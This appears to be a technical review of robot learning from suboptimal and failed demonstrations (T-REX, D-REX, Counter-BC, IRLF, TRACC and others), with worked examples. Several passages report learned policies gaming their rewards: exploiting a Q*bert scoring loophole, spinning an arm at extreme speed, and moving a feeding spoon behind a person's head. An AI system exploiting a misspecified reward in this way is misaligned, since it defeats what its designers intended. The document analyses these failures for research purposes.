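D-REX also outperformed its best demonstration on HalfCheetah and Hopper, although GAIL scored higher than D-REX on Hopper. Both papers report the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

The huge Q\*bert scores are poor evidence that either method inferred the demonstrator's goal. The T-REX policy repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the board for points, which no demonstration showed, and its learned reward was only weakly related to the real score. The D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, the T-REX reward favoured long games over winning ones.

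Both methods also need a lot of practice. D-REX trained each running policy for a million steps. At ten steps a second, a real arm would have to move continuously for about 28 hours, not counting time spent picking up dropped objects.

### Noise is not much like a novice

Random noise is a questionable substitute for human mistakes. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the effect of noise depends on when it occurs. A random action may have no effect while the gripper is crossing an empty table, but the same action during a grasp can ruin the attempt. They add that noisy runs may cover only a narrow range of the ways to do a task badly.

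Consistent errors cause a different problem. If a lagging joystick makes every demonstration overshoot by three centimetres, the cloned policy will overshoot too. D-REX will rank the runs with the least added noise highest, and these will overshoot most consistently, so the reward may teach the robot that overshooting is part of the task. A person ranking the attempts could avoid this, but only if some attempts overshot less than others.

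*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) found that rewards trained on D-REX's cloned runs were also fragile under covariate shift. Its alternative, SSRR, still uses noise to produce worse attempts.

### Measuring progress by time

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* uses time instead of rankings. Its method, LfCD-GRIP, assumes that people reach the right goal but the controls slow them down. It gives each demonstrated state a value of δ raised to the number of steps left before the goal. With δ = 0.98, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of 0.13, and one ten steps away has a value of 0.82. The robot's reward for a move is the resulting rise in value, whatever action it used.

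An earlier version of this idea gave values near zero to states outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. LfCD-GRIP fills in these values when the robot leaves the demonstrated states and later returns to them. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path at a point where people had 60 steps left to the goal, and rejoins it five moves later where they had ten left. The four states in between receive values as if 50, 40, 30 and 20 steps remained, so the robot is rewarded for every move along the shortcut.

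A robot arm learned to pick up an object from joystick demonstrations in which it could move along only one axis at a time. After training in simulation, the real arm picked up the object in 12 seconds, while a policy cloned from the demonstrations took 100 seconds. Self-supervised reward regression (SSRR) failed to learn a successful policy from such constrained demonstrations.

This approach depends on the demonstrations ending at the goal. If a novice drops the cup and the recording stops there, the approach assigns the highest value to the cup being on the floor. To learn from failed demonstrations, a robot needs something other than time to identify success.

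### Recovering the action the person meant

Counterfactual Behavior Cloning (Counter-BC) infers the intention behind each action instead of a reward for the whole task. It needs no rankings and no practice by the robot. Sagheb and Losey assume that all the demonstrators are trying to convey one fairly simple policy, and that their errors make it look more complicated than it is.

For each recorded action a, Counter-BC considers every action within a distance Δ. Sagheb and Losey call these counterfactual actions, because the person could have meant them but did not perform them. The policy may choose any of them, and training encourages it to choose one with confidence.

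Suppose someone lowers a cup towards a shelf, and the recorded speeds at five neighbouring heights are 4, 6, 5, 4 and 6 centimetres a second. A flexible network trained by ordinary cloning may learn to copy these changes in speed. With Δ = 1, a steady speed of 5 is within the allowed distance of every recorded action, so the policy can fit the whole movement with that one speed, even though the person used it only once.

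The loss for a recorded state s and action a is:

loss = −Σ R(s, a′) · log π(a′ | s), over all actions a′ in the set

Here π(a′ | s) is the policy's probability for a′, and R(s, a′) is that probability divided by the total probability of the set. In practice, the algorithm samples a limited number of actions from each set. If a set has three actions, each with probability one third, the loss is 1.10. If one action has a probability of 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each, the loss falls to 0.39, whichever action has the 0.9. But if 0.9 of the probability lies outside the set and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly inside it, the loss rises to 3.40.

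This explains why the policy is confident and stays near the demonstrations. Its simplicity comes instead from the network, which tends to give similar actions in similar states unless the loss requires different ones.

Ordinary cloning is the special case in which Δ = 0. The set then contains only the recorded action, R equals 1, and the loss becomes −log π(a | s). Weighted cloning also uses a set with one action but lets R vary, so it can copy or ignore the action but cannot correct it.

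At the other extreme, a very large Δ allows any action anywhere. A policy that always takes the same action would have a low loss, even if that action had nothing to do with the task. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling the actions to a maximum size of 1 and setting Δ between 0.2, for skilled teachers, and 0.5, for beginners.

### Counter-BC in simulation and on an air hockey table

Twenty students demonstrated three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart and driving around a track. Sagheb and Losey also used the robomimic data for moving a can. The table shows how much better Counter-BC performed than two other methods on each task.

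| Compared with | Intersection | Pole | Driving | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
| Cloning with memory | 8% | 51% | 276% | 15% |

The driving figure looks impressive mainly because the car trained by behavioral cloning covered only about 4% as much distance. The gain on the can task is more informative about robot arms because the demonstrations came from six operators of differing skill.

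The researchers also created artificial teachers that made different kinds of errors. Counter-BC generally did best when the errors were spread around the right action. When the teacher was usually perfect but occasionally made a random error, BCND sometimes did better, because the most common action was the correct one. Without noise, all the methods performed about equally well. Setting Δ too high made Counter-BC worse than ordinary cloning.

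In the real-robot test, the same 20 students each spent two minutes using a joystick to make a robot arm hit an air hockey puck. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Sagheb and Losey trained policies on 10 to 160 seconds of this data, ten times for each amount. Counter-BC hit the puck more often and took less time per hit than ordinary cloning, BCND and a method that weights states by estimated expertise. The arm also moved less per hit with Counter-BC than with ordinary cloning or BCND. It did not move significantly less than with the weighting method, but with that method the arm often stayed near its starting position and missed.

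Some of the advantage may come simply from making the robot's actions less random. A policy trained by ordinary cloning learns how much people's actions vary, so a robot that samples its actions from the policy will reproduce their jitter. Always taking the policy's average action would remove that jitter without any counterfactual sets.

Counter-BC also has trouble with consistent errors. If everyone overshoots by the same amount, every set contains the overshoot and may also contain the correct action, and both explanations are equally simple. The method doesn't suit tasks that require several different behaviours either. It will probably learn only one route if people pass an obstacle on both sides, and only one task if the demonstrators were teaching different ones.

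### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

A learned reward can rank every demonstration correctly without capturing the goal. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf and a lamp stands beside that shelf, better attempts may always bring the cup closer to the lamp. A reward for approaching the lamp then fits the ranking perfectly, but if someone moves the lamp, the robot will carry the cup toward the lamp instead of the shelf.

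Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such mistakes in three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated attempts by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does with a cloned policy, but ranked each pair of attempts by the true reward. They trained the reward network on 52,326 comparisons, using the same kind of loss as T-REX.

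A learned reward can do well on unseen comparisons but still produce a poor policy, a failure called reward misidentification. It occurred in all three tasks.

| Task | Unseen pairs judged correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, for example, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124.

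In most of the feeding attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward network learned to give higher rewards for a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than a smaller distance. The difference was +10 when the spoon was ten centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 when it was at the mouth, and −10 when it was ten centimetres behind. The robot therefore received a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

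The reaching arm folded up and spun. High speed was correlated with slightly better attempts in the training data, so the network gave it a small reward. Reinforcement learning then drove the arm to speeds far beyond any in the data, where that reward became large. T-REX is useful because it extends trends beyond the best attempt, but this causes problems when a trend is accidental.

This also shows why accuracy on unseen pairs is a poor safety check. Those pairs come from the same kind of attempts as the training data, but the new policy is trained to reach states where the reward is high. The condition in the D-REX paper depends on the largest error in any state, and the test doesn't cover the states where that error is likely to be.

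### What makes misidentification more likely

Tien and colleagues varied the data and the network to see what contributed to the problem. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because there the network misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Leaving information out of the reward network's input was even more damaging. In a separate feeding comparison, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the input included everything relevant, but only 4.0% when it left out the food. In the second case, the robot spilled the food and still brought the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though its input also left out the food. The reward network's input may therefore matter more than the policy's.

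Errors in the comparisons also made the policies worse, even though accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. T-REX had still performed well on Hopper with about 15% of comparisons wrong, but that evidently doesn't hold for every task.

For the scratching task, neither more comparisons nor a larger network solved the problem. Penalising the robot for leaving the range of the training data also failed, because the robot found new ways to exploit the reward. Performance improved greatly when the researchers gave the network an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, but someone who can program a detector for proper scratching has already defined much of the task.

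*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the underlying problem reward confusion. It is closely related to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though its training reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

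### Asking why one attempt was better

A robot cannot infer what a person wants from behaviour alone, so researchers have looked for extra information that people can easily give. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each preference comparison.

ReCouPLe represents each attempt as a list of numbers and uses a language model to turn the reason for preferring one attempt over another into a list of the same length. It then splits each attempt's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it. In the stricter version, training requires the first part to explain the preference and the second to contribute equally to both attempts' scores.

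Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task. They then swapped the colours. On the picking task, the accuracy of a reward trained on camera images fell from 83% of pairs before the swap to 17% afterwards. On a pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Random guessing would give 50%, so these rewards depended on colour.

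With one reward trained on four tasks together, the strict version of ReCouPLe was correct on 96% to 100% of pairs after the swap. Part of this improvement came from the data, since the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Joint training without reasons raised accuracy to between 53% and 87%. With only two tasks, picking and pushing, adding reasons raised accuracy on picking from 17% to 71%.

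People may not have to explain every choice. In a version without camera images, ReCouPLe ranked 78% of picking pairs correctly after the colour swap when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. A reward trained on the picking task alone, with no reasons, ranked 54% correctly. But a program supplied the preferences and reasons, and its reasons always named the right feature. A novice might say "because it was faster" about an attempt that was also safer, and so direct the robot to the wrong feature.

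A person can also show what matters by changing the scene. If someone moves a glass away from the robot's path but leaves the arm where it is, the robot can learn that the distance to the glass matters, not the arm's position. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) combines such changes with corrections to the robot's movement. Its method, FERRET, learned features that an earlier method could not learn from the robot's movements alone, although some versions applied a preference too widely. The researchers have yet to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

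## Can a robot learn a task from failures alone?

A robot can learn a simple task from failed demonstrations alone, as long as a person or an automated check can recognize when it succeeds. In one experiment, a robot arm started from two failed attempts to stand a foam block on end and succeeded after four or five tries of its own. In harder simulated tasks, however, avoiding past failures generally worked less well than searching near the demonstrator's last attempt. Newer methods have used a single video of someone failing to teach a simulated humanoid to jump onto a box, but they need a pretrained model to infer the goal.

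### Using disagreement between attempts

T-REX can also learn from attempts that are all poor, but somebody has to rank them. Grollman and Billard's method in *Donut as I do* (2011) uses the differences between failed attempts instead of rankings. A companion paper, *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), states the method's two assumptions: the person is trying to do the task, and they try to correct their failures.

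If both conditions hold, the parts on which the attempts agree are probably correct, and the parts that vary are probably wrong in all of them. This lets the robot do rough credit assignment without labels on individual moments.

### The donut distribution

The robot first fits a mixture of bell curves to the recorded positions and velocities. For any position, this model gives a probability distribution over velocities. After successful demonstrations, the robot would simply move at the average velocity. After failures, it replaces each bell curve with a "donut", which is low in the middle and higher around it:

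D(x) = γ · N(x; μ, Σ/r_α²) − (γ − 1) · N(x; μ, Σ/r_β²)

Here N is a bell curve centred at μ, and Σ is the variance of the original curve. Grollman and Billard set γ to 2 and make r_α smaller than r_β, so the donut is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrow one.

Suppose the failed attempts pass through one position at an average of 10 degrees a second. If the wide curve has a standard deviation of 2 and the narrow one has 1, the donut's height at 10 degrees a second is 2 × 0.20 − 0.40 = 0. It rises to 0.11 at 11, peaks at about 0.19 near 12 and falls to 0.05 at 14. The donut is symmetric about 10, so the robot will try about 8 or 12 degrees a second.

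How far the robot moves from the average depends on an exploration parameter:

ε = 1 − 1 / (1 + V)

V measures how much the velocities vary. When V is 0, ε is 0 and the donut distribution closely resembles an ordinary bell curve, so the robot copies the person. When V is 9, ε is 0.9 and the robot stays well away from the average. One weakness is that V has units, so the same attempts give a different ε when measured in degrees than in radians.

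At each step, the robot searches for a peak of the combined donuts, starting the search at its previous velocity to keep the motion smooth. If the trial fails, the robot adds it to the model and tries again.

### A block and a basket

Grollman and Billard tested the method on two tasks that need the right speed at the right moment. In one, a foam block stuck out over the edge of a table, and the robot had to flick it upright from below without toppling it. In the other, the robot's arm started out touching a catapult and had to build up force quickly enough to launch a ball into a basket on the opposite wall. Members of their laboratory guided the robot by hand to produce ten training sets for the block and three for the basket, each containing two failed attempts.

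Grollman and Billard compared the donut with PoWER, a method that averages earlier attempts, gives more weight to those with higher rewards, and adds random noise. For this comparison, both methods received a reward based on camera measurements of how close each trial came to success. The table shows the average number of attempts needed to succeed, with standard deviations where they reported them.

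| Learner | Block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with reward | 4.3 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.6 |
| PoWER, with reward | 4.6 ± 2.2 | 11.0 ± 5.3 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.1 | 3.5 ± 1.7 |

The donut did no better with the reward than without it. Its average lead over PoWER is small for the block, and its lead for the basket could easily be due to chance with only three training sets. The difference in consistency is more convincing. The donut's averages and standard deviations imply that, with the reward, it always needed four or five tries for the block and seven or eight for the basket. Grollman and Billard attribute this consistency to targeted exploration, since PoWER varies every part of the motion equally. They add that PoWER might become more consistent with different exploration settings. PoWER also normally starts from a successful demonstration, so these tests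 put it at a disadvantage.

The robot received no reward, but a person helped by watching and stopping it when it succeeded. Grollman and Billard thought random exploration was unlikely to solve either task but did not include it in the comparison. Both tasks used only one joint, which kept the search small.

In *Robot learning by observing humans activities and modeling failures*, Michieletto, Rizzi and Menegatti tested the donut on a robot's failed copies of human throws. They transferred 34 recordings of actors throwing a ball properly to a small humanoid robot, and 23 of the throws missed the basket because the robot's arm differs from a human one. Using only those 23 misses, the donut generated 15 new throws, and 11 went in. A single throw based on the average of the misses failed.

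This result is less impressive than it looks, because the donut's success may have depended mostly on where its peaks happened to fall. Although the donut is designed to avoid the throws it is given, it scored 13 out of 15 when it started from the 11 successful throws. It scored only 4 when it started from all 34.

### One distribution with many holes

The donut becomes less reliable with more joints. A robot with one joint never gets far from positions the person visited, but a robot with two soon reaches positions nobody demonstrated, where the model's velocities may be meaningless. Nearby donuts can also fill in each other's holes, which makes a known failure more likely again.

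For harder tasks, Grollman and Billard therefore describe a whole attempt with a few settings, such as the speed and angle of a golf shot. They fit one broad bell curve to the person's attempts and put a hole at each failure. With a single setting x, the formula is:

P(x) ∝ N(x; μ₀, Σ₀) · Π [1 − exp(−(x − μₖ)² / (2σₖ²))]

The symbol Π multiplies together one term for each failure k, where μₖ is the position of the hole and σₖ is its width. To choose its next attempt, the robot draws values from the bell curve until it accepts one, accepting each with a probability equal to the product of these terms.

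With one hole at 1.0 and a width of 0.2, the acceptance probability is 0 at 1.0, 0.39 at 1.2 and 0.86 at 1.4. A second failure at 1.5 adds a hole of the same width, which lowers the probability at 1.4 to 0.86 × 0.12, or about 0.10. Each hole multiplies the acceptance probability by a factor between 0 and 1, so adding another can only lower it.

### The person's last attempt was a better guide

Six people attempted simulated minigolf and an abstract task in which only one combination of settings was correct. Grollman and Billard compared seven ways of searching for a solution from the failures. Some methods left holes of a fixed width in the search space around failed attempts, some made the holes grow or added new ones after each robot trial, and some gave later attempts more influence. One method ignored the holes and searched around the person's last failed attempt.

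Searching around the last attempt was the best method overall, though all the methods did about equally well on tasks where many settings worked. The table shows the average number of robot trials before success on one of the difficult tasks with a single solution. Grollman and Billard chose these results to illustrate poor performance.

| Failed attempts by the person | Bell curve, no holes | Fixed holes | Holes weighted by recency | Around last attempt |
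|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,356 | 6,547 | 4,331 | 335 |
| 8 | 13,000 | 274,418 | 176,828 | 64,756 |
| 9 | 147 | 80 | 83 | 45 |
| 18 | 1,061 | 759 | 597 | 420 |
| 29 | 60 | 59 | 56 | 198 |
| 33 | 446 | 135 | 187 | 51 |

Searching around the last attempt was fastest for four of the six people. Fixed holes were also faster than the plain bell curve for four people, though for one of them by only a single trial, and they made the two slowest searches much slower. One reason may be that a hole excludes less of the search space as the number of settings grows. A hole that covers a fifth of each setting's range covers only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the combinations of four settings.

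The comparison probably favours the last failed attempt, because these people kept trying until they succeeded, so their last failure came shortly before a success. When someone gives up instead, their last attempt may be no better than the earlier ones.

Grollman and Billard concluded that the main problem was a lack of feedback during the robot's trials. In the abstract task, colours gave people feedback on the settings they tried. The robot learned only that each trial had failed, so it could not tell whether it was improving. For example, finding one correct position among 1,000 takes about 500 guesses on average if the guesser learns only that a guess is wrong, but at most ten if the guesser also learns whether it is too high or too low.

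### Are people's failures better than random guesses?

A 2013 follow-up, *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* by Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, included the comparison with random search that the earlier work lacked. Thirteen people played a version of ping-pong through a humanoid robot, which struck a catapult with one arm to launch the ball and swung a racket with the other. The players hit the ball in 53 of 266 trials.

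Rai and colleagues then started the multi-hole method from either five human attempts or five random settings. When it had to learn only the delay between launch and swing, the two starting points worked about equally well. When it also had to learn the launch speed, it learned faster from the human attempts. This makes sense because five random settings cover the range of possible delays much better than they cover the possible combinations of delay and speed.

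This is evidence that people's attempts are useful starting points, but not that failures alone are enough, because the five attempts could include successes. Rai and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to successful human trials and measured how bad each failure was by its distance from the curve's centre. The successful trials therefore gave the robot a measure of improvement, which the minigolf experiments lacked. Most of the learning used this curve rather than trials on the robot.

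The holes also helped the real robot cope with drift in its motors, which usually made a successful setting stop working after about four repetitions. After each new failure, the multi-hole method added a small hole and tried nearby settings, and the robot hit the ball in five to eight of every ten trials. Rai and colleagues tested this only for the delay.

### When the start and end are known

A simple "failed" label can be enough if the robot already knows where the movement should start and end. In *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021) gave a robot one demonstration, which collided with an obstacle the robot could not detect. Their method searched for a smooth path between the same two endpoints that stayed away from the failed one. The first path also hit the obstacle, so the user labelled it as failed and the method added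 it to the data. After three rounds, the path cleared the obstacle.

The endpoints specified most of the goal in this example. In another test without successful demonstrations, the path avoided the failures and passed through the required points but did not have the shape the person wanted. The wrong shape would matter if the robot were writing a letter rather than reaching around a box.

### Getting the goal from other data

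Without endpoints or some other indication of the goal, a robot can learn to avoid failures without learning the task. If the demonstrations show a person dropping a cup, for example, the robot can avoid that failure by never touching the cup, but it will not have learned to put the cup on a shelf. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trains a policy to differ as much as possible from undesirable demonstrations, using a larger unlabelled collection that may contain both good and bad ones. The method did better than several others on simulated benchmarks.

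UNIQ does not require anyone to identify successful examples, but its unlabelled data may contain many. Hoang and colleagues argue that, in theory, the result does not depend on the quality of this data. However, the final policy comes from weighted cloning, which cannot be expected to produce a skilled grasp if the data contains nothing like one.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) also learns from recordings marked as examples to avoid. It estimates which state-action pairs are risky when only whole recordings are labeled, and it produced safer policies without reducing task performance. This problem is narrower than learning a task from failures alone, since a risky recording may still show how to complete the task.

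A robot could also learn about human goals in general before seeing a particular failure. In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) trained a network on videos of people's mishaps, labeled with the moment when each action stopped going as intended. They tested whether the network's features helped to predict descriptions of what people were trying to do and what went wrong. The first guess for the subject, verb or object was right 36% of the time on average. This was a modest improvement over the 30% reached by both a network trained on successful actions and one with random features. The training videos showed intended actions as well as failures, and no robot acted on the predictions.

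### Finishing what a failed video started

Idrees and Choi (2026), in *Track-and-Complete*, combine an inferred goal with the useful beginning of a failed attempt. Their method, TRACC, starts from a single video:

1. Software reconstructs the person's movement and adapts it to a simulated humanoid robot.
2. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, infers the goal. It also proposes three reward functions and estimates when the attempt became unrecoverable.
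3. The robot learns to follow the person's movement up to about that moment.
4. The reward for following the person then fades out, and the robot learns to finish the task from the task reward alone.

The resulting policies walked along a log in 100% of trials, kicked a football into a goal in 100%, kicked a target in 99%, jumped onto a box in 76%, did a handstand in 56% and did a backflip in 42%. Policies trained with the same task rewards but without the person's movement usually stayed upright but never completed any of the six tasks.

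Copying a failed attempt past the point where it visibly goes wrong sometimes worked better than stopping there. In the handstand video, the vision-language model put this point at about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the robot did best when it followed the person until about 6.7 seconds, because by then the movement had brought it upside down onto its hands and it only had to hold the position.

TRACC does not need a successful demonstration, but it needs a lot of other help. Idrees and Choi chose videos with a useful beginning, defined success for each task themselves, and kept the proposed reward that led to the most successes. They did not test whether an unrelated video of someone jumping would work as well as the failed box jump. All the results come from simulation, and none of the tasks requires skilled use of the hands.

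### Treating a failure as success at something else

A robot can also learn from its own failures. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told a robot arm to put a green container in a bowl, but it often picked up a roll of tape instead. They used a vision-language model to label such runs with an instruction that matched what the robot had done, such as "move the tape to the bowl". This turns a failed run into a successful example of a related task, even though no one intended the movement.

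The new instructions solve a specific problem with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Xu and colleagues used. GRPO compares several runs of the same task:

advantage = (reward of this run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all eight runs in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing from them. If three of the eight put the tape in the bowl, and the instruction is changed to match, those three have an advantage of about 1.3 and the other five about −0.8. The robot can then learn which actions move an object into the bowl, and later apply them to the container.

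On a real arm, success at the original task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 practice runs, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. The new instructions have to match what the robot did. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, shuffling the instructions between groups of runs reduced success from 94% to 0%.

The real robot did not learn from failures alone, however. Its pretrained policy had trained on 20 demonstrations of each of nine other tasks before the robot began practising, and a person judged whether each run had achieved the original goal. The method also needs varied failures, because a robot that always misses the same object in the same way gives the vision-language model nothing useful to describe.

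## What do failures add when there are also successes?

Failures help a robot work out why the successful attempts looked the way they did. A robot cannot tell from ten good recordings of a cup passing well clear of a glass whether the person was avoiding the glass or just taking the shortest route. A recording of a collision, labelled as a failure, can settle the question. In simulated benchmarks, adding a few bad demonstrations to a single good one raised one method's average score from 79 to 94, where 100 is expert performance. The evidence from real robots is more limited, and people staged many of the failures.

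### Rewards that fit the same successes

Suppose the reward for putting a cup on a shelf has this form, and the robot has to infer c:

reward = 1 × (cup on the shelf) + c × (collisions with the glass)

Every successful attempt scores 1 regardless of c, the score for touching the glass, because none of them touches it. The demonstrations are therefore optimal whether c is −10 or 0. A robot that learns that c is 0 will behave well only until the glass is in its way, because it has learned no penalty for touching it.

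We can now add an attempt that the person labelled a failure, in which the cup hit the glass once on its way to the shelf. This attempt scores 1 + c, so c must be negative if a failure has to score less than a success. The label works like the rankings in T-REX, but it has only two levels, so it does not show how bad a collision is.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the whole set of rewards that fit the data instead of choosing one. Each demonstrator adds the condition that their behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated amount. Each new condition either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

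Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. With one demonstrator, the best behaviour under the true reward scored 0.389 below the maximum under the learned reward. With 20 demonstrators, the gap fell to 0.043, although each performed poorly alone. With a maximum-entropy method, the gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that suboptimal experts can shrink the set of possible rewards when an optimal expert is also available.

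Both results require a known limit on how bad each demonstrator is. No such limit is known for a novice who drops the cup. A failure label marks an attempt as bad without limiting how bad it was, so a method needs another way to use it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, developed a method, IRLF, that learns a reward from successes and failures together. It describes each moment with features φₖ, such as whether the robot is within a metre of a person, and gives each feature a weight:

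R(s, a) = Σ wₖ φₖ(s, a)

A feature expectation, μₖ, is the total of feature k in each attempt, averaged across attempts. If three attempts spend 0, 1 and 2 steps within a metre of a person, μ for that feature is 1. The algorithm calculates the same average for a policy by working out how the policy would behave from the demonstrations' starting positions.

Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the most random policy whose feature expectations match those of the successes. IRLF keeps this constraint:

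μₖ(policy) = μₖ(successes), for every feature k

It then adds a term that rewards differences from the failures. If zₖ = μₖ(policy) − μₖ(failures), the method maximises:

randomness of the policy + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

The multipliers θₖ are free to vary, and the penalty constant λ stops them from growing without limit. Solving for them gives each feature a failure weight:

wₖ(failure) = [μₖ(policy) − μₖ(failures)] / λ

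The reward uses the sum of this and a success weight. After each round of training, the algorithm raises the success weight slightly if the policy shows the feature less often than the successes do, and lowers it if the policy shows the feature more often.

Suppose the current policy averages 1 step per attempt close to a person, the failures average 3, and λ is 2. The failure weight is (1 − 3) / 2 = −1, so the robot loses an extra point for every step close to a person. If the next policy takes no steps there, the weight falls to −1.5.

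### Why shared features need not cancel out

Someone may steer a robot to the correct person but then let it bump into that person. If successes and failures had opposite effects on the reward, reaching the person would add nothing to it.

IRLF avoids this because the failure weight depends on the gap between the policy and the failures. Suppose the successes always reach the target and the failures reach it 90% of the time. Once the policy always reaches it too, the failure weight with λ = 2 is (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.05. This is so small that the success weight almost entirely determines how much the target matters.

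Early in training, the failure weight can be negative, which wrongly discourages the policy from reaching the target. If the policy reaches the target only 10% of the time, for example, the weight is (0.1 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.4. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large λ, so that the failures have almost no influence, and lower it gradually. They introduced this schedule to stop training from oscillating, since the failure weight jumps to its new value while the success weight moves in small steps. The schedule should also reduce the early push away from the target.

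The constraint limits what failures can change. The success weight adjusts until the policy matches the successes, and it can offset any failure weight on the same feature. A fully trained policy therefore has to meet the same condition as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Failures can still speed up training and determine weights that the successes leave open. For example, if no successful attempt starts near a person, the policy will rarely approach one from those starting positions, so the success weight for closeness to people will hardly change. Failures that start near people can immediately make the failure weight for closeness negative.

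### Three simulated settings

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF on a simulated grid, where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. A program generated the failures by pursuing a bad reward, so they were competent attempts at the wrong task. The experiment had three settings, which differed in the goals behind each set of demonstrations.

| Setting | Successes pursued | Failures pursued | Effect of adding failures to the training data |
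|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Target, no collisions | Collisions | Better at the intended task, about the same score on the failures' reward |
| Overlapping | Target, no collisions | Target and collisions | Better at the intended task, and still went to the target |
| Complementary | Target only | Collisions only | Better at the intended task, and a lower score on the failures' reward |

In the complementary setting, the policy avoided collisions better than the successful demonstrations did. Those demonstrations didn't indicate that collisions were bad, so the policy must have learned this from the failures.

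In the contrasting setting, IRLF learned a clearly lower reward for the area around the obstacle than for its surroundings, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning gave both about the same reward. IRLF kept its advantage even when the successes came from as many as 2,000 starting positions and the failures from only five. However, that comparison was made after 60 rounds of training, so part of the advantage may have been faster learning.

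IRLF also did better in a simulated factory, where an agent had to clean, paint and join two parts. The failures came from an agent that valued cleaning and painting one part but avoided joining it to the other. The policy learned from both the successes and the failures performed almost as well as the one that had produced the successes.

### The telepresence recordings

For a more realistic test, Shiarlis and colleagues used a telepresence robot, which lets someone move around and talk to people from a distance. An expert drove it towards a person 47 times while avoiding someone else who was standing or walking nearby. For safety, the researchers collected the 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately driving into people, following them or stopping too close to them.

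The true reward for polite driving was unknown, so the researchers used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward from the successes and another from the failures, and treated both as true rewards. They then generated new demonstrations from these rewards and tested how well each method learned from them. IRLF scored substantially higher than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the reward inferred from the successes. The methods scored about the same on the reward inferred from the failures, probably because imitating good driving was enough to avoid the staged behaviour.

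This test is easier than learning from people. The "true" rewards were weighted sums of the same 1,401 features that IRLF used, so IRLF could represent them exactly. A person may care about something that the features leave out, such as whether the robot approaches from behind a pillar. The robot also never ran a learned policy. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the mathematics of IRLF than for its use around people.

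### Matching the time spent in each place

IRLF needs someone to choose useful features. Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodic imitation*, instead describe a task by how much time the demonstrations spend in each part of the space of possible states. Their method adds up the time distributions of the positive demonstrations and subtracts those of the negative ones:

target distribution = Σ wⱼ × (time distribution of demonstration j)

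The weight wⱼ is positive for a success and negative for a failure. A controller then plans movements so that the share of time the robot spends in each region is as close as possible to the target share. The controller needs a model of how the robot moves.

Suppose successes spend 10% of their time in some region and failures spend 50% there. If a failure has half the weight of a success, the region's value is 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.50, or −0.15. That is lower than the value of an unvisited region, so the controller will tend to keep away.

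Behaviour common to the successful and failed attempts cancels out in this method, unlike in IRLF. This helps with balancing a pole on a cart, one of the tasks in the study. The pole starts out hanging down, so both kinds of attempt spend time in that position, and subtracting the failures makes the upright position more prominent. The cancelling could do harm in a task where the robot must pass through a doorway that every failed attempt also passed through. The method also ignores the order of events, which matters little when wiping a table but a lot when a robot must pick up a cup before moving it.

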